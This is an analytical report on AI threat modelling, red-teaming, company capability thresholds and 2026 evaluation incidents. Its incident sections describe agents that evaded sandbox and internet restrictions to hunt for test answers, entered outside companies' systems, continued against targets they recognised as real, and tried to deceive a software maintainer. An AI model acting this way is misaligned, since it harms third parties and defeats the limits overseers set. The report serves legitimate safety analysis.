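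There is also evidence that giving testers freedom doesn't always lead them to explore a variety of risks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) studied six exercises from public reports, most of them by AI companies. Developers often gave testers broad aims, hoping they would explore many risks. But some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and harder attacks may have gone untested. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while red-teaming in two of the exercises reportedly lasted six or seven months before release.

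A set goal prevents this drift. It also makes it possible to compare the team with an attacker, which IAPS (2024), an AI policy think tank, urged NIST to encourage. IAPS called for "adversary simulation", a realistic imitation of attackers with ample resources, persistence and strong motivation, to find catastrophic misuse. A team can't do this unless someone has decided who the attacker is and what they want.

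A developer can use both kinds of exercise because they serve different purposes. Early free exploration may reveal a threat, which the developer can turn into a new profile and then set as the goal of a later team. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives open-ended red-teaming its own section in a template for company safety policies, separate from the standards for model evaluations. A developer makes a mistake if it runs only exploratory exercises and presents the results as evidence that a particular attacker would fail.

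### Threat models that nobody states

Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. Some papers never stated a threat model, so they sorted the papers by the one "implied or specified in each". In some papers the attacker could only type requests, while in others the attacker could tamper with the model's training or had a great deal of computing power. A defence that stops one of these attackers may do nothing against another, so the results are hard to compare. Feffer and colleagues suggest that researchers be asked in future guidelines to state and defend such assumptions.

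Of the papers, 69 covered only risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 covered only risks that Feffer and colleagues regard as unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information, and 14 covered both. Feffer and colleagues think the emphasis on disputed risks is misplaced, but how they group the risks is also open to argument. They count bomb-making instructions as a disputed risk, partly because such information is already available elsewhere.

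All six company and public exercises found harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The problems may have been small, or the developers may have fixed them, but the public reports often gave too little detail to tell. Feffer and colleagues also suggest that an internal team may hesitate to recommend blocking a release, while an outside team may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. They conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety that does little to provide it. They propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including whether the team's resources realistically match the adversary's.

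Since then, the guidance has clearly improved. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft and UK AISI's principles both give developers specific instructions for connecting a test to an attacker. It is harder to show that practice has improved as much. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues still found that AI red teams often left their threat models implicit, or chose threats without checking them against evidence of what real attackers do. They also cite a complaint that researchers pursue small gains in attack success rates without asking whether a web search would have produced the same material. RAND avoided that mistake by giving some of its teams internet access but no AI model. Sinha and Feffer worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews, and neither paper could cover work that companies keep private.

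A red-teaming tool can also impose a threat model that the team didn't choose. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and related tools, 18 of which could run tests directly. Some offer a fixed set of prompts aimed at one kind of attack, which is convenient but can't simulate an attacker who adapts. More than half used AI to judge the answers, and none explicitly provided for human scoring. A team that picks a tool because it is easy to run may get a precise success rate for an attacker quite unlike the one in its threat profile.

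## How developers tie threat models to capability thresholds

Test scores and red-team findings lead to a decision only if the developer has said what result would be bad enough to act on. Large AI companies do this in safety frameworks, which are public policies that name the harms a company tracks, set capability thresholds for them, and describe the safeguards it will add when a model reaches a threshold. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies that published such frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The frameworks began as voluntary, but laws in the EU and California now refer to them.

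### The harms each company tracks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, sets four thresholds.

| Threat | Threshold | What a developer should argue convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
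| Novel chemical or biological weapons | AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop one | The same, for well-resourced groups too |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI that people rely on heavily could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | The AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | Neither state-backed users, nor insiders, nor the AI itself will become a serious danger |

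The last column is Anthropic's recommendation to the whole industry. Its promises about its own models are weaker in places.

Cyberattack is not among the four, although Anthropic does restrict models because of their hacking ability. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two forms in which Anthropic released its latest model in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Because the policy has no threshold for hacking, outsiders can't use it to predict what level of hacking skill would make Anthropic tighten these safeguards.

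OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. A model that can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help is Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

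OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. Measurability is a sensible requirement, because without a test nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. But it also means that a severe threat can stay off the main list because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI has separate Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet all five criteria.

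When OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Just over two months later, it had to apply the highest cyber threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. OpenAI was right not to wait for proof, because a company that waits for certainty may first learn of a model's dangerous capabilities through an attack.

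The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misalignment. It sets critical capability levels, with early warnings triggered at lower levels. The CBRN level concerns attackers with low to moderate resources. Gemini 3 Pro set off the early warning for cybersecurity, giving Google notice that a later model might reach the critical level.

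Meta tied its thresholds most directly to threat models. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, it started from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and planned to identify threat scenarios that could produce them. A model reached the highest threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. This makes the reason for the threshold clear, but the word "uniquely" again makes the result depend on release order, because Meta's model would not reach the threshold if a rival had already released an equally capable one.

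### Two levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, contain most of what NIST asks for in a threat profile. The table sorts the policy's wording into the four fields.

| Field | CB-1: known types of weapon | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
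| Chain of tasks | Make or obtain a weapon, then use it | Take a new weapon from design to use |
| The model's part | Significant help | Replacing a specialist of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred |
| Harm | Potentially catastrophic damage | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |

For CB-2, Anthropic asks what the team could do with the model that it could not have done with the best AI of 2023. Using a fixed date means that gradual progress is counted. If Anthropic compared each model with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a weapons expert's level of skill without any one model making much difference. OpenAI similarly compares its models with the tools available in 2021 when assessing how much they help novices.

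The thresholds leave out the more detailed parts of a threat model. Anthropic lists the stages of developing a novel weapon, but it doesn't say in the policy how likely a team is to fail at each stage today, or how much help at one stage would be worrying. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision may well be an improvement, but readers who haven't seen the full threat model have to take that largely on trust.

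### From Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has applied different standards of proof to CB-1 and CB-2. For CB-1, it has tended to say that it treats a model as having the capabilities, as it did with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. That wording lets the company apply the safeguards without proving that the model can help someone build a weapon. For CB-2, it decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and so far it has found that none has.

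The CB-2 decisions rest mostly on exercises with people. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier Mythos model, found that the decision depended mainly on the model's failures in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The model did not provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas, or well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. People are probably better than automated tests at judging whether a plan would work, but exercises with people are slow and involve few participants.

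Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in November with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and one about rare-earth elements. Both appear to be safe proxies for work on weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
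- 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario, said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The first two results measure speed, and the gain looks alarming. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the model seems to have let people do in two days what would otherwise have taken three weeks. But CB-2 is about expertise, and a team that lacks a world-class specialist can write a plan faster without making it workable. The feasibility scores are closer to what the threshold describes, and they support Anthropic's decision. So do the graders' comments that the model often cited research that had little to do with the problem and overrated the originality of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature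 and at computational analysis, but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

The teams' significant trouble with the product and its tools weakens the case. Anthropic says the trouble was not necessarily the model's fault, and a real group with more time and better software might avoid some of it. The scores may therefore understate how much Mythos 5.2 could help such a group.

Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on each system card, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but objected to how Anthropic decides. It collects a lot of data and then makes what he considers an intuitive judgement, without having said what higher number would have changed its answer. Each new model does modestly better than the last. He expects some model will eventually bring a sudden change, perhaps because someone finds a way around its usual failures, and he is not convinced that these tests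 would reveal it in advance.

Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That is honest, and a score fixed in advance could turn out to be badly chosen. But a company that decides what its results mean only after seeing them, with a finished model ready for release, has an obvious reason to conclude that the model is still short of the threshold.

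### What happens when a model crosses

A threshold protects people only if the developer acts when a model crosses it. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its policy now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do.

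GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its existing "ASL-3" protections at both weapons thresholds. These include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), controls on who gets exemptions, and security against theft. At CB-2, Anthropic would also extend these protections to more uses and tell policymakers about the most worrying ways someone might develop a weapon. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends security strong enough that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to steal or modify a model. Mythos 5.2 could therefore have crossed CB-2 without Anthropic being obliged to meet, on its own, the standard it recommends for such models.

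Anthropic makes a stronger commitment for cases where it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model capable of automating AI research. It will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, made a related complaint about OpenAI's framework. It approved of the clearer structure but found almost nothing on how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Without such a requirement, a company can keep a promise to have safeguards even if they are poor.

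### What the ratings found

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Under their standard for risk modelling, a company should work out how each risk would lead to harm and use the result to justify its capability thresholds. It should also be able to explain why its safeguards would keep the remaining risk acceptable once a model reaches a threshold. They criticise companies for not publishing these step-by-step causal pathways. The median score for risk identification, which includes risk modelling, was 16%, and combining the best practices would have given 47%. Most companies scored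 close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. They track familiar categories such as CBRN and cyberattack but describe no process for noticing new ones.

Vague wording makes the frameworks harder to enforce. Many companies say they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, but don't make clear who would decide. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for companies' own risk management than for helping outsiders hold companies to account.

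The scores are low partly because the frameworks are compared with methods that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. The scores also measure companies' written commitments, which can differ from their practices. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Reading the framework would not have revealed this. Anthropic's 34% also applies to a policy that the company replaced two months after the ratings appeared.

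### METR's reviews of Anthropic's case

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that explains its threat models and argues that its remaining risks are acceptable. The August report, *Risk Report* (2026), has three threat models: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment model is the most formal, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out.

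Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. Anthropic also claims that if a model were misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Another claim is that the threat modelling itself is sufficient. Companies don't usually argue this explicitly, and doing so gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

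Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was probably low, basing this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

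The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker with each new model. If the July models were safe mainly because they couldn't carry out serious sabotage unnoticed, then once their successors can, the argument for safety would have to rely on the safeguards and alignment evidence that METR found less convincing. Under its policy, Anthropic accepts that an early case may rely heavily on limited abilities and expects to need better evidence later. In the report, the company also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes.

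Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would have been too optimistic about monitoring, one of the main safeguards. The Jurkovic review was fairly light and relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

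The threshold for automated research has caused more disagreement. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

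Mowshowitz went further and objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The policy's test is whether progress has doubled. Anthropic explains that if AI would normally become nine times more powerful in a year, measured by computing power and better algorithms combined, doubled progress would make it 81 times more powerful (9 × 9). At 1.9 times the normal pace, the figure would be about 65 (9<sup>1.9</sup>).

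That is close enough to the threshold for small choices to determine whether a company acts. It matters whether METR's figure measures the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, which Anthropic treats as different because doubling research effort may not double progress. The decision also depends on how confident a company must be before acting. A company that waits for its best estimate to reach 2 would not act at 1.9, but one that acts when it can't rule out a doubling, as OpenAI did over hacking, probably would.

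### Why companies keep the details private

The reasons Anthropic gives for redacting a risk report are legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Public safety is the strongest reason when a threat model covers weapons.

Much of what companies withhold is sensitive for other reasons. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is commercial, but it is arguably also about safety, since faster rivals could leave everyone less time to prepare. Either way, readers get METR's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them.

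Stelling and colleagues answer that, without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a company has set its thresholds in the right place or planned an adequate response. Anthropic has already described the team it has in mind for CB-2, including its budget, its qualifications and the scale of harm it might cause, so it could probably also say what feasibility score would worry it without helping anyone build a weapon.

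As a compromise, developers can give independent reviewers private access to material redacted from public reports. Under Anthropic's policy, a full external reviewer sees everything except what the law requires the company to withhold, and publishes an opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable and whether they affected any disagreement. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and can raise concerns. But a full external review is automatically required only when the public report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the automated-research threshold. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be under that threshold, so its own decision meant the requirement did not yet apply.

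## How threat models have held up against experiments and incidents

Outsiders can't read most of the evidence behind a company's thresholds, but they can compare a published threat model with what has happened since. Companies and governments have predicted that AI would help novices work towards biological weapons, that it would make cyberattacks more numerous or more skilful, and that a model might do harm nobody intended. By the end of 2026 there was some evidence on each prediction.

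### Novices in a real laboratory

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold for biology describe much the same threat, in which a model meaningfully helps people with little training make a known type of weapon. RAND's 2024 exercise tested only whether models improved written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models helped people do the practical work.

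The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that stood in for dangerous work. They worked alone, without protocols or anyone to ask, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

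The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Before the trial, subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted the result, and Hong and colleagues made their own assumptions to decide how many participants they needed.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

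The forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.25. The trial's 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it doesn't exclude their figure. But they clearly overestimated how many novices would finish. They predicted 27% of those with AI, which would have been about 21 of the 77 people in that group, and only four finished.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the success rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

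The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In one core task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with AI also got further through the tasks, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

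After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, which weakens it somewhat, but it uses much more of the data than the main measure.

The companies' thresholds don't define "significant help" numerically, so whether a 1.4-fold increase confirms the threat model depends on how the term is interpreted. The increase might alarm someone worried about many potential attackers, though about 95% of the people with AI still failed, even in a laboratory that a real attacker would first have had to obtain. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

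The trial is more informative about which tasks are difficult. The researchers had expected one hands-on task to be hard because people usually learn such skills from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI completed it. Participants with AI had more trouble with a task that required exact designs and the right materials, which the models often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A developer that had assumed manual skill was the main obstacle would have had to revise its threat profile.

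The trial may have understated the help a real attacker would get, because participants could work only during the four-hour sessions and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more were no more successful in the one task where the researchers could check this. In other ways, the work was easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the equipment, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

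The biggest limitation is the models participants used, which were mainly from the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation. GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the study ended. Later models may no longer have weaknesses such as errors in technical designs, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 involved a much newer model, but participants only wrote reports, so those tests can't show whether it would have helped more people complete the practical work.

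A trial like this takes months to plan, run and analyse, so developers will nearly always have replaced the models it tested by the time the results appear. It can still correct lasting assumptions about people, such as how often novices fail without help, but its estimate of what AI adds should be relied on only for a limited time.

### More attacks or more skilful ones

Published threat models for cyberattacks, including the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guideline and OpenAI's two cyber thresholds, considered that AI could increase both the scale of attacks and the skill behind them. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI was mainly adding speed and scale.

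In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their software. Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assessed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit (a working way to take advantage of the flaw).

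The evidence of a jump was strong for exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had considered the two models equal, partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

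The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of credits for using Mythos Preview, so the increase may reflect how hard people were looking. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already run other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and gave four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

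Epoch AI also predicted that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber defence, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency said attackers had become faster and more persistent and that their costs had fallen, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Many used software originally made for red teams, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

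This is mostly growth in scale, as Rodriguez and colleagues had described. It also fits the U.S. AI Safety Institute's point that some targets had been safe only because attacking them wasn't worth an expert's time. The NCSC's warning was mainly for organisations that neglect basic security, which low-effort attacks would reach first. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case from September in which a suspected criminal used a group of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours.

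The autumn's attacks don't directly test Epoch AI's prediction, because the models the NCSC described were cheap and open, and its account doesn't mention Mythos. But they show a gap in threat models that cover a single developer's product. A company can keep its best model away from criminals and still see attacks increase, because attackers need only a model good enough to use against badly defended targets.

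Some evidence of growing skill also comes from outside the laboratory. Techzine reported that in May 2026 Google said criminals had probably used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that Google had intervened before they could use the exploit in a large campaign. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), dated 1 December, responds to a new test result. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

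Within eight days, the NCSC reported that attackers were doing nothing new and that models had become much more capable. Both can be true, because most attackers don't use the best models and don't need them. The published threat models predicted increases in both the scale and the skill of attacks, but the increase in scale reached real victims first. They gave much less detail about when each would arrive, which matters more to a hospital deciding how quickly to replace its old software.

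The NCSC's account can't be used to test the numerical predictions. Murray and colleagues predicted a noticeable increase in ransomware attacks per gang once AI could solve a certain set of tasks, and the account's phrase "a marked rise" is too vague to compare with that. The account also doesn't distinguish new attackers from existing ones who attack more often. Murray and colleagues assumed that defenders would not improve in response to AI, but defenders were using it too. In November the head of the NCSC said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

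### What a missing attack can show

That article, from 3 November, also said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two statements are about different things, but the first came too early to show that the threat was exaggerated, because victims take time to notice attacks and agencies take time to count them.

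A quiet period is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is either 1% or 10% a year, with both equally likely. After a year without an attack, the probability that the 10% figure is right should fall only from 50% to about 48%. After ten quiet years it would still be about 28%. Ransomware attacks are so frequent that a year without any increase would be far more informative.

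Successful precautions may also explain the absence of an attack. If Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview, the restriction removed some of the evidence that would have proved it right. The threat model can still be tested by checking Anthropic's claims about what the model can do, as Epoch AI did. But both sides should be careful about citing the absence of a disaster.

### Harm with no malicious user

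Sometimes harm goes unreported because nobody has looked for it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, the first of them in April. Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

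OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, shared discoveries, and entered parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, where they obtained some private data. They were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

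Much of this effort was unnecessary, even for cheating. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, in many cases for days, but carried on because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

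Anthropic's cases had a more ordinary cause. Its models were instructed to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text, and were told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using. The three models responded differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the targets were real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, while a newer research model stopped.

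Other developers had similar cases. Meta said one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third party's service after Irregular mistakenly left the model with internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists Meta as the third major developer to report such a case. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

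Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a fictional company name in one test accidentally matched a real web address, which affected several of Irregular's customers. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that it was one of them. Willison (2026) noted that Google knew about three cases of its own in July but made them public only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google thought they didn't warrant disclosure because its model had stopped each time and caused no harm. Google may have judged the damage fairly, but people who write threat models also need to know about harmless cases.

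AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access deliberately on. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive a software maintainer. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five for that model. Anthropic's review found a rate of about one run in 23,500 across a much wider range of tests. The rate evidently depends a great deal on the task and the setting.

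### Why a profile of an attacker misses them

A threat profile in NIST's format begins with an actor, but these cases had no actor to name, because the testers wanted to measure the models and did not intend to harm anyone. An analyst could have correctly described every gang, state and lone amateur and still not have anticipated that a company's systems would be broken into by accident.

Analysing only misuse may have increased this risk. If the danger is a malicious customer, a test run by trusted staff looks safe, and switching off safeguards is the right way to measure what a model can do. All these developers and testers followed that logic. Anthropic now says a test environment containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and that it needs to change how it models such threats. The UK AI Security Institute had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models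 were weaker, and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

Threat models for loss of control held up better, though they tended to describe a different kind of failure. Google argued, for Gemini 3 Pro, that a model would need to understand its own situation and hide its actions very well to cause severe harm through sabotage. Anthropic's incidents happened partly because the models misunderstood their situation and mistook real companies for fictional ones. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, so Google's argument still stands for severe harm. But they show that a model can break into a real company without the abilities Google tests for.

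The companies also disagree about what went wrong. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI describes its models' behaviour as misaligned and blames, among other things, agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks and training that had rewarded cheating. Correcting the settings would probably have prevented Anthropic's cases. Incorrect settings are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's cases, where the agents defeated existing controls, and for the UK institute's, where some agents went beyond the task even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

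These tests had reduced safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incidents are better evidence about the developers' workplaces, where models run with fewer restrictions and often before anyone knows what they can do.

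### A federal definition

US agencies had begun work on this kind of harm before the summer. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on managing AI incidents. The resulting report covers harm from malfunction and unintended actions as well as from misuse and attacks on AI systems, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The actions must break explicit or implicit limits that the operator imposed to set the task's scope or ensure human oversight.

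The agencies also distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source of the incident, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face. A control incident can happen without any hacking, for example if an agent makes payments that nobody authorised.

Under the October definition, an event can be a control incident even if it harms no outsiders. In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. The internet access came about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, and would probably have been a control incident on its own. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk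 of a control incident without causing one, and recommend that organisations set criteria for recognising both incidents and near-misses.

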